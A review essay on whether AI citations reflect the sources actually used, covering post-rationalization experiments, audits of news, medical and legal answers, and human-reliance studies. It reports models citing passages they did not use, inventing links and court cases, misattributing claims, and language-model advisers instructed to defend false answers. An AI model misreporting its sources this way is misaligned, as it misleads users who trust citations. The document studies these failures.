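Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalization by giving questions from real users to Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere built for answering from documents. When asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two of its five passages. The researchers then added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address and ran the model again with that passage included. It gave the same answer but also cited the Nixon passage. Adding the name did not make the passage evidence of who appeared in *Rocky*, so the model had apparently matched words without regard to what the passage said.

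The model cited altered passages in 12% of cases when they were unrelated, like the one about Nixon. The rate was 55% for passages that the first answer had cited for something else, and 57% (273 of 476) for passages that the model had judged relevant but had not cited.

In this test, 57% of the planted passages attracted a citation. That shows less than Wallat and colleagues' summary, that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, because the original citations could stay in place beside the new one, as they did in the Carl Weathers example. The figure also leaves out about a third of the reruns, in which the original words did not reappear in the answer. If those reruns counted as cases where the model did not cite the planted passage, the rate would be 39%.

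### The same test with a control

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so a citation to the altered passage had to replace the old one. They also counted every case, whether or not the planted words reappeared in the answer.

In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" from that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still among its passages.

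A model might sometimes cite the altered passage even without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtract the rate at which this happens:

attributable rate = *P*(model cites the passage | words planted) − *P*(model cites the passage | words not planted)

In their main test, the second term is zero by construction. They plant words only in a passage that the model did not cite for that sentence, and removing those words restores the original input. The model always gives the same output for the same input, so it again does not cite the passage. On Natural Questions, which Wallat and colleagues also used, 52 of 371 citations (14.0%) followed the planted words.

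The control matters much more when the words are planted in a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence. For this test on Natural Questions, Khan and Bhuyan chose only passages that the model had cited without any planting, so the control citation rate was 100% across the 69 cases. After planting, the model cited the passage somewhere in its new answer in 58 cases, or 84%. Without the control, that figure would suggest widespread post-rationalization, but the attributable rate was −15.9 percentage points. When they counted only citations on the sentence that supplied the planted words, it was +13.0 points.

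The main rate is much lower than 57%, and the difference probably comes from the model, the citation format and the way the researchers counted, rather than from the control. Command R+ had not cited the passages behind the 57% figure before the planting either, so the subtraction would have changed that figure little.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model. In that training, a program compares the agent's final answer with a reference answer and rewards a match. The table gives the attributable rates in the main test:

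| Questions | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent clearly improved on the original model. This is unsurprising, because an agent that finds the right answer but cites the wrong passage still gets its full reward. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search did worse, though the study could have missed changes of less than about seven percentage points. Khan and Bhuyan gave the models five fixed passages so that they all had the same evidence. This may have put the agents at a disadvantage, because they had learned to run their own searches. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original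 model.

### What a moved citation shows

If planting four words in another document changes which document the model cites, the model's choice of source is sensitive to wording, but this does not show where the answer came from. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the article about him in both runs and attached the wrong citation number in the second. Conversely, a model that always answered from memory would pass the test if it cited the Ledger article regardless of what was planted elsewhere. The measured rate could therefore be higher or lower than the true rate of post-rationalization.

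Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may instead have been following instructions when it cited the altered passage. They had told it to answer only from the passages, and the planted text contained words from its answer. This explanation seems weak in the Ledger case, where the planted fragment stops before it names the role, but they did not check by hand how often it might apply. Neither study tested a current frontier model.

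Research on the internal activations of one model suggests why a few words can be enough. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B simple questions, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", and gave it either a document that contained the answer or an irrelevant one. They then copied activations from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to start a citation or to end the sentence.

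The decision to cite depended heavily on matching the name "Uganda" in the document with "Uganda" in the question. Changing the activation at the second "Uganda" could restore or break the citation, although the question was identical in both runs. The activation where the model produced the answer mattered less than van Dort and Heuss had expected. Strengthening the components involved could restore over 90% of missing citations, with hardly any effect on the answers.

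They conclude that a shallow process, running alongside the one that produces the answer, may determine whether a model cites a source. That would fit the planting results, but they studied only one small model, with one document at a time. They also did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they could not test whether the two processes are separate.

### Changing the fact itself

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly whether models use the passages they are given. For example, if a model answered "1982" and the passages gave the same year, they replaced it with a false year in every passage and asked again. A model that then gave the false year must have used the passages. If it still answered "1982", they counted the answer as coming from memory.

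The share of answers from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest of six models to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. These figures depend heavily on how the researchers altered the passages. With Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the false year was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. A model that answers from memory may well have read the absurd date and rejected it, rather than ignored the passage. More usefully, in about a quarter of cases the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, reported the false value, gave the true one and objected that the source seemed wrong. In an earlier version of the test, the measured rates were roughly twice as high because the researchers had forgotten to change the passages' titles, so a model could read the right year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics".

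Models usually used the passages even when they already knew the answer. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the answers without passages, but it followed the altered passages in 191 of those cases. *MemoReason* (2026) found something similar with documents about fictitious variants of real people and things. Models did worse on these documents, but their wrong answers were rarely the real-world facts they might have remembered.

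Removing a passage is a much weaker test than changing a fact in it, because a model that loses one passage can often get the same fact from another or from memory. If the fact is changed in every passage, the model has to use either the new version or the one in its memory. Both tests are interventions in Woodward's sense, but only changing the fact shows whether the answer depends on what the passages say. *ContextCite* (2024) uses removal. It runs the model many times with random parts of the input left out, then scores parts by their contribution to the answer. When Abbas and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-7B, it did no better than chance at telling answers from memory apart from answers taken from the passages.

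Abbas and colleagues also found that automatic checks of support could not identify answers given from memory. They say this is unavoidable, because a model that answers from memory will cite a passage that agrees with it. That is a good argument about ordinary use, but their experiment does not show it to be true. Qwen2.5-7B gave 35 answers from memory, all with citations, and none of the cited passages still contained the value in the answer. A competent checker should have detected the mismatch, so the failure may be due more to a weak checker than to a limit of citations.

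### Whether it matters that the model used the source

Once the engineer with the 6 m beam has read the clause that sets the allowable stress at 140 MPa, the clause is her reason to believe that figure. That reason is just as strong if she later learns that the assistant recalled the figure before finding the clause.

The best argument that it doesn't matter whether a model used the sources it cites is that a source's support for an answer doesn't depend on the model. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls sources that support an output corroborative, and points out that if another model gave the same answer, the same sources would support it. People also cite this way. A scientist who has known a fact for years will look up a paper to cite for it, and several papers may do equally well. In *CiteGuard*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026)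 report that people asked to identify the paper an author had actually cited succeeded only 69.2% of the time. The CiteGuard system also found valid alternatives to the cited papers.

Proof that the model used the passage it cited would not fully protect the engineer from being misled. Suppose the system retrieved one old passage that gives 140 MPa and four newer ones that give 125 MPa. A model that has memorized 140 and selects a passage that matches it will cite the old one, and she will find the figure she expected when she checks. A model that took its answer from the old passage would mislead her just as badly. In both cases, she needs to see the passages that disagree.

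Whether an assistant uses the source it cites matters much more to someone responsible for the system. Imagine that a hospital's assistant gives a drug dose it learned in training and cites the hospital's guideline, which lists the same dose. Every check finds the citation correct. Then the hospital lowers the dose in the guideline, and the assistant keeps recommending the old one. Checking whether the guideline supports the answer could reveal the problem only after the change, perhaps after a patient had received too much. Changing the dose in a test copy of the guideline could have revealed it beforehand.

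Whether a cited source shaped the answer also matters to the refused loan applicant. If her postcode led to the refusal, but the bank's assistant cites a rule about debts that also supports it, she will dispute the wrong reason.

These different needs explain why researchers give opposite advice. Buchmann and Gurevych want models to cite a relevant source even for facts they can state from memory, because the reader needs something to check. Wallat and colleagues want statements from memory to have no citation or to cite "model memory". Without a citation, the engineer would not get the clause she needs, but a citation alone could make the hospital wrongly confident that the assistant follows its guideline.

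A system could in principle show a supporting source and separately indicate whether the answer came from it, but nobody can yet reliably tell where an answer came from. When Abbas and colleagues tried to automatically flag answers that came from the model's memory, at most 45% of the flags were right. Their detector mainly picked up whether the model already knew a fact, and models often follow the passages they are given even when they already know the fact.

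## Audits of cited answers in news, medicine and law

A reader can check whether a source supports an answer by opening the link and reading, without knowing where the answer came from, but few people do. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports a 2026 Reuters Institute survey in which 4% of respondents said they always or often click from a chatbot to the original source, against 19% for search engines. The 4% is a share of all respondents, many of whom don't use chatbots for news. Most knowledge about citations in public products comes from auditors who opened the links and read the pages.

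### News

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools in February 2025 and published the results in March in CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. An ordinary Google search for any of these excerpts returned the original among its first three results.

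The researchers checked by hand whether each tool had the right article, publisher and address. More than 60% of the 1,600 answers were wrong. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, signalled doubt only 15 times and never declined to answer. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more right answers than the free ones but also more wrong answers, mainly because they declined less often.

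The tools had to find the source of a given text, whereas users normally ask a question and receive an answer with sources attached. These figures therefore do not measure how often sources fail to support ordinary answers. The researchers also ran each query only once, and most of the models they tested are now obsolete.

A larger audit by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, came closer to ordinary use. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. Audiences had actually asked these questions, which included "Is Türkiye in the EU?" Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. There were significant problems with sourcing in 31% of the answers, with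 accuracy in 20% and with missing context in 14%.

The sourcing figure includes bad citations, answers with no source, and answers that credit a source in a way nobody can verify. Gemini accounts for much of it, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Gemini gave no link to any specific page in 42% of its answers. Without Gemini, the overall rate would be about 18%. The rates also varied from 14% to 51% between broadcasters, which the EBU thinks is partly because the journalists applied the scale differently.

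Gemini often named a broadcaster as its source without citing it. In an answer about the Los Angeles fires, it listed the main causes "according to CBC News", but none of its five links led to the Canadian broadcaster. The auditors had begun every question with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and the EBU suspects that Gemini responded by adding the broadcaster's name without using its material. The audit can't confirm this because it recorded only Gemini's answers, not what caused them. To test it, researchers would have to ask the same questions without the request and compare the answers. The request may also have made false attributions more common than they are for people who ask about the news without it.

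The BBC had run a similar test on answers from December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of the BBC's answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. In July 2026 the EBU was still quoting its 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

Audits of newer products have mostly checked facts rather than links. UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors* reports that, before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the start-up Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 40% of answers from eight chatbots. The non-profit Innovating for the Public Good found a clear factual error in 5.1% of answers from seven chatbots, or 10.9% when misleading claims were included. The two audits covered the same election and some of the same products, so much of the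 gap probably comes from the choice of questions and from what each auditor counted as an error.

Companies can also dispute which version of a product auditors test. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that Claude gave wrong or outdated information on one in three voting questions in the second audit. Anthropic objected that the auditors had partly used its programming interface, where some safeguards may not have been active. The auditors replied that they had compared the interface with the public website and found similar results.

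Researchers at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, the chatbots were usually right, but several gave the correct year for England's latest major football trophy on some days and a wrong one on others. Asking each question only once would not have revealed this inconsistency.

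In another case, Gemini was asked how many migrants reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. It took a running total of 14,526, subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July and reported 12,210. The subtraction is correct, but the running total also included arrivals on 1 August, so the answer was too high. A reader could have confirmed both numbers in the sources without noticing the error.

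These audits do not show that people would do better without chatbots. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by NPR and NewsGuard in which chatbots were less likely than search engines to pass on false claims from foreign propaganda, although the AI summaries above search results did worse.

### Four ways a citation can fail

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health information, lists three tests for a citation: the source exists, it supports the specific claim, and it is good enough for the reader's purpose. A citation that passes all three can still mislead if the answer omits something important that the source contains. The EBU audit contains an example of each of these failures.

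Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all gave the Norwegian broadcaster NRK credible-looking links to pages that did not exist. Across the audit, some invented links pointed to the broadcasters' own sites. Readers can easily notice a dead link, but it is harder for them to tell why it is dead. NRK worried that they would think it had removed an article on a controversial subject without explanation.

More often the source is real but does not support the claim. Asked whether Viktor Orbán was a dictator, Perplexity answered that Tagesschau, a German news programme, "describes Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal". The Tagesschau page it cited contains no such description. The link works and the publisher is reputable, so a reader has to read the whole page to find the error.

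A cited source can exist and agree with the answer but still be weak. Gemini cited an eBay listing when NPR asked it about China's exports. A listing can show that somebody is selling a Chinese product, but it is little evidence about a country's trade. Auditors have to judge whether a source is good enough for the question. Several broadcasters objected to Wikipedia as a source, for example, though it would satisfy most people on a question like where Elon Musk was born.

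The hardest failure to spot is an omission from a sound source. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of "the 219 analyzed extreme weather events in 2024", or about 11%. The source lists 219 disasters, but researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of them in detail. Climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, or 86%. Strictly speaking, the word "analyzed" makes ChatGPT's sentence false, but a reader who looks for 219 and 25 in the source will find both and may well mark the citation as correct.

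The first two failures do not always occur together. The reviewers in *Prompt matters*, a study of chatbot answers about a urological disease, needed a category for cases where a link led to a different source from the one named but that source still contained the information. Such a citation would fail an audit that only tests whether the named source exists, but pass one that only tests whether the linked source supports the answer.

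### Medical references

Checking by hand whether sources support an answer is slow, and in medicine it takes a doctor's time. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents SourceCheckup, which automates most of the checking with language models. It splits an answer into separate statements and checks each one against the sources the answer cites. In an early version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), GPT-4 agreed with doctors 88% of the time about whether a source was relevant.

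The published study covered seven models and 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. In the best-known result, about 30% of the statements made by GPT-4o with web search, a 2024 system, had no support in the cited sources, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.

Together, those two numbers show that unsupported statements were concentrated in certain answers. If they had been scattered at random, an answer with five statements would have had an 83% chance of containing at least one, but the actual share of answers with one was much lower. A doctor who finds that one citation is sound therefore has some reason to trust the others in the same answer, but not enough to leave the citation for a dose unchecked.

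An unsupported statement can still be true, since a model may state a fact found in any textbook but cite a page that does not mention it. SourceCheckup measures whether the cited sources support a model's statements, not how often its medical advice is wrong.

Without a search tool, a model has to produce references from memory and is more likely to invent them. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, on the intensive care of neurological patients, tested models without search tools. The paper describes its results as a baseline from a single point in time that does not reflect systems set up to retrieve documents.

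### Legal research tools

Lawyers can buy research tools that search databases of cases before answering. LexisNexis advertised that the linked citations in its product were free of hallucinations, meaning invented content. Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested claims like this in *Hallucination-Free?*, released in 2024 and published in a journal in 2025. They asked products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters just over 200 legal questions and checked the answers by hand.

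The study counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. By that definition, the legal research products hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, did worse. So retrieval helped, but less than the advertising might have led a lawyer to expect. The advertising could still have been literally true, since a link can lead to a real case that doesn't say what the answer claims.

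In one example, the LexisNexis tool presented the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as the current standard for abortion restrictions. The case does set out that test, but the Supreme Court overruled it in 2022. A lawyer who read the linked opinion would have found the test the tool described, and would have had to check how later courts treated the case to catch the error.

### Invented cases in court

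The best-known failure is *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit over an alleged injury on a flight. The plaintiff's lawyers filed a brief in a New York federal court that relied on decisions nobody else could find. One of the lawyers had got them from ChatGPT, which answered yes when he asked whether one of the cases was real. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He did not object to lawyers using reliable AI tools, but said they remain responsible for the accuracy of what they file. He also faulted them for standing by the decisions after the court had questioned them.

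Asking the model was not a check, because the same system had produced the invented case. Later decisions have clarified what lawyers must do instead. In *Ayinde*, decided in June 2025, the High Court in London said that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's research. In one of the two matters before the court, a solicitor had used his client's research, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist.

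In September 2025, a California appeal court said in *Noland v. Land of the Free* that the lawyer responsible for a filing must personally read and verify every citation in it, whether or not the citation came from AI. The lawyer in that case had written a draft, used ChatGPT to improve it, and filed the result without reading it through. Of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief, 21 were made up. The court fined him $10,000.

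A lawyer who fulfils this duty would catch a missing case or a false quotation, but might miss the problem with *Casey*, because reading the opinion is not enough to find it. A lawyer who has checked the case properly, like the engineer who has read the clause on allowable stress, does not need to know how the model came to cite it.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which courts dealt with material invented by AI. It had more than 500 entries by the end of 2025. This total doesn't measure how unreliable the tools are, though people sometimes quote it that way. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of filings that lawyers and unrepresented litigants prepared with AI, which nobody records. Five hundred bad filings would be 1% of 50,000 but 0.01% of five million. The database can also grow even if the tools are getting better,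 because more people use AI or because judges have started to look for fakes.

The database also leaves out every fake that nobody noticed, and there is no good way to estimate how many there are. In *Noland*, the lawyers on the other side had good reason to check the brief, but they did not notice the false citations until the court raised them. This was partly why the court refused their request to make their opponent pay their fees.

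## Experiments on how explanations change people's judgments

The opposing lawyers in *Noland* missed the invented quotations even though they had good reason to look for mistakes. Most people who read an AI system's answer have less reason to look. Researchers test whether an explanation or a link helps people catch errors by showing them the same answers with different explanations attached and comparing what they decide.

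### Why trust ratings mislead

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well a response justified its answer. Responses with an explanation scored 5.52 on average when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Without an explanation, right answers scored 2.58 and wrong ones 2.81. Explanations roughly doubled the ratings, but the ratings didn't indicate which answers were right.

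An explanation can make people more confident in their answers without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 students to work out the missing panel in visual patterns. The students chose the right panel 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing an AI system's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation of that answer. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation.

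Researchers prefer to measure reliance, which is how often people adopt the system's answer, separately for right and wrong answers. A good explanation would increase reliance on right answers and reduce overreliance, which is reliance on wrong ones. If an explanation increases both, it has only made people more compliant.

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that even this measure has problems. Suppose a bank's system predicts that two applicants with identical files will repay their loans, and only one does. By this measure, a loan officer who followed the advice both times relied on it appropriately once and inappropriately once, although she had no way to tell the two cases apart. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether she had reason to expect the system to do better than she would.

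They also point out that people can rely on an AI system perfectly, accepting its answers only when they are right, and still get poor results. For example, a system might correctly name the object in a photograph one time in ten. Suppose two people can always tell when it is right and otherwise decide for themselves. The one who is 80% accurate alone would reach 82%, and the one who is 50% accurate alone would reach 55%. Reliance figures therefore need to be read together with the accuracy of the final decisions. The ideal is complementary performance, where a person and a system together do better than either would alone.

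### Explanations with and without sources

Kim and colleagues gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The researchers prepared answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity and presented them as coming from a fictitious assistant called Theta. The answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither, and each participant saw every combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

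| What came with the answer | Followed it when right | Followed it when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without any support, people followed wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answer usually seemed more likely.

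Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links alone had the effect a good explanation should have, increasing reliance on right answers by about 6 percentage points and reducing it on wrong ones by 10. When people got both explanations and links, they followed wrong answers about as often as when they got neither.

Whether designers should remove explanations and keep the links may depend on how often the assistant is right. Theta was right 50% of the time, and people were right 52.6% of the time with links alone and 51.5% with links and an explanation. If people reacted the same way to an assistant that was right 90% of the time, they would be right 69.2% of the time with links alone and 74.2% with both. Either group would do worse than somebody who accepted every answer, who would be right 90% of the time. Links alone would then be the better choice mainly where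 following a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong and had supplied links, people who opened at least one got the answer right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who opened none. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful and done better anyway. Even people who opened a link usually got the answer wrong in these cases, although the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

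Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers included evidence that contradicted their own conclusion. For example, Theta's wrong answer about Brazil said that more than two thirds of South Americans live there, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still followed the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions were accidental and occurred in only three questions, so the difference may partly reflect the questions themselves.

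### Citations to random pages

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues tested the effect of worthless citations by having 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. The chatbot's answers came with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations led to web pages that a search engine had found for that answer. For others, they led to pages found for somebody else's question. Participants could see a page's address by hovering over the citation number.

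People rated answers with citations as more trustworthy than answers without them, even when the citations were random. Relevant citations raised trust more than random ones did, but five citations raised it no more than one. Participants checked just under 10% of the answers that had citations (193 of 1,976). They had less trust in the answers they checked. Checking may have disappointed them, or they may equally have checked because they already had doubts.

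Ding and colleagues searched for pages only after the chatbot had answered, so all of these citations were post-rationalized. They measured trust, not whether people believed false answers, so their experiment does not show that random citations cause mistakes. It also does not contradict the finding that links reduce overreliance, because the links in the overreliance experiment led to useful pages. Together, the two experiments suggest that people trust an answer more when it has any citations, and that the quality of the citations matters mostly to the minority who check them.

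### More persuasive explanations

Language models can also argue for an answer more or less forcefully. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this affects people's decisions. The 320 participants each judged 20 cases from real records. Half predicted whether a person's income was above a threshold, and half predicted whether a pupil would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 70% of cases. A quarter saw only the prediction, and the others also saw a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

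Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups, although the researchers had expected more persuasive explanations to make people less accurate. Explanations did affect reliance, but only the neutral ones clearly increased it compared with showing the prediction alone. Extreme persuasion seems to have been less effective, perhaps because people found it unconvincing.

An exploratory analysis suggests why people could rely more on a fairly accurate system without becoming more accurate themselves. With explanations, they followed both right and wrong predictions more often, and the increase was at least as large for wrong ones. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs a separate test. They also found that people took longer to decide after reading an extremely persuasive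 explanation.

The explanations were unlikely to help much. Participants could already see that a pupil studied for five to ten hours a week, had never failed a class and wanted to go to university. They could learn from an explanation that these facts made a pass likely, but they couldn't check whether this pupil was an exception.

### A task where explanations helped

Cohen and colleagues found a large benefit from explanations on a different kind of task. They gave each of 80 students ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. ChatGPT-5 answered each question, and the researchers picked questions so that six of its ten answers were right. Students who saw only the model's answer were right 48.5% of the time. Those who also saw its explanation were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 60% for the model itself.

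The explanation helped students both when the model was right and when it was wrong. They accepted right answers 89.2% of the time with the explanation and 62.5% without it. They corrected wrong answers 27.5% of the time without the explanation and 47.5% with it, which is still less than half. Accepting more right answers accounted for 16 points of the 24-point gain in accuracy, and correcting more wrong ones accounted for the other 8.

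This is one of the few experiments in which a model's explanations clearly improved decisions, but it was small, with 20 students in each group. Every group used AI, so the result does not show that students did better with the model than they would have alone. The paper also reports identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for the correction of errors. This may be a copying mistake, and it makes the second result harder to assess. Marusich and colleagues cite a less encouraging experiment by Bo and colleagues, also with LSAT questions. When the model was wrong half the time, people who used it did slightly worse than the model alone.

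### Whether the reader can check the explanation

The difference may be because a reader can check an argument about a logic question against the question itself, but could not check the prediction about the pupil this way. Suppose the reader has to choose the fact that most weakens this argument: a shop's sales rose after it repainted its front, so the paint attracted customers. If the model's answer is "The shop also cut its prices that week", with the explanation that the price cut could have caused the increase, the reader needs only the passage to see that this is right.

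Fok and Weld think that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. In their main example, a system says that a maze has a way out. A person can verify this only by solving the maze, unless the system also draws the path, which can be checked at a glance. Many hard problems in computer science also have solutions that take very long to find but can be checked quickly.

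An explanation that helps with one question can be useless for a slightly different one. If a path drawn through a maze crosses a wall, people can see that the path is wrong, but this doesn't show that the maze has no exit. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, drawing the path to only one proves little. Fok and Weld predict that people would benefit from seeing the shortest path to each exit.

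On this account, whether an explanation is faithful matters little to a single decision. The path would prove that there is a way out however the system found it, even if the system drew it after settling on its answer. Conversely, highlighted words may faithfully show why a model called a film review positive without showing whether the review is positive. The reviewer may have praised the special effects but concluded that the film was terrible.

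To support their account, Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier experiments. In five of them, explanations let people verify the answer, and all five showed complementary performance. None of the other 24 clearly showed complementary performance due to explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations were verifiable after the results were known. One of the 24 involved written reasons for answers to logic questions, and they classified those reasons as not verifiable. By that classification, explanations should not have helped the students with the LSAT either.

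They could reply that verifiability is a matter of degree. The same LSAT experiment supports this, because a third group of students read explanations written by human experts and were right only 55.5% of the time. The questions were the same, so the type of task cannot fully explain why the model's explanations succeeded. Students rated the model's explanations as clearer than the experts', so they may also have been easier to check.

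The results for visual puzzles are harder to reconcile with the account. Anyone can check an explanation such as "each row adds one triangle" by counting the triangles. Yet when Cohen and colleagues gave such puzzles to another 100 students, those who saw explanations did no better than those who saw only the answer. People may find it difficult to apply a description in words to a pattern of shapes. But the puzzle explanations also came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the task.

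Being able to check an explanation is also not enough if nobody does. People still usually followed Theta's three self-contradictory explanations, which contained evidence against their own answers. An explanation seems to help readers catch errors mainly when they can check it, have the knowledge to do so, and take the trouble.

### Advisers who are always wrong

People who cannot check individual answers might still learn which advisers to avoid. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model. The researchers told the model which answer to defend and allowed it to make false claims.

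The third experiment had 420 participants and was the most demanding for the adviser. In the first four rounds, the adviser was always right or always wrong. In the fifth, it argued against the correct answer about which the participant had been most confident. Some participants learned the right answer after each round, while others got no feedback. Instead of a conversation, some received a bare hint, which named an answer and gave no reasons. The table shows how often participants gave up their correct answer in the last round:

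| Form of advice | Adviser had been right | Adviser had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Bare hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Bare hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Participants who received feedback learned to resist an adviser that had misled them. Without feedback, participants gave in to an adviser that had been wrong four times at least as readily as to one that had been right four times, though the ten-point difference between the groups may be due to chance. Conversations changed far more minds than bare hints did, even though the adviser was always wrong in this round.

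In an earlier experiment without feedback, participants rated the adviser that was always wrong as making more mistakes than the one that was always right. But in the last round they adopted the always-wrong adviser's answer 89% of the time and the always-right adviser's 90% of the time, so their ratings again did not predict their behavior. Participants were easy to persuade in that round because it used questions they were unsure about.

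Conversation did help people tell right advice from wrong in the first four rounds of the third experiment. Participants without feedback who disagreed with the adviser adopted its view 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Hints showed no such difference, so the arguments must have contained something that helped people judge them. When Jones and colleagues combined all four experiments, they found that this difference depended on how confident people had been. At 90% confidence, the model persuaded people about 17 percentage points more often when it argued for the truth than for a falsehood. At 50% confidence, the difference was about one point. Arguments therefore seem least informative for people who don't know the answer.

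These figures come from models instructed to persuade. An ordinary assistant does not normally set out to defend a false answer, but it can still argue confidently for one by mistake. Participants also had difficulty telling error from deceit. In the first experiment, those who noticed that their adviser was often wrong thought it about equally likely that it was mistaken and that someone had told it to mislead them.

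### Doctors, lawyers and programmers

Professionals know far more about their subject than the participants in most of these studies, so they might be able to use an explanation to catch an error. In the best-known test of this, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some cases included predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

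Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heat maps, and the difference between those two figures was not statistically significant. Fok and Weld had suggested that a highlighted spot outside the lung could alert a doctor to a faulty diagnosis of lung cancer. In this trial, heat maps did not reliably protect clinicians from a biased model, even though the maps highlighted irrelevant parts of the image.

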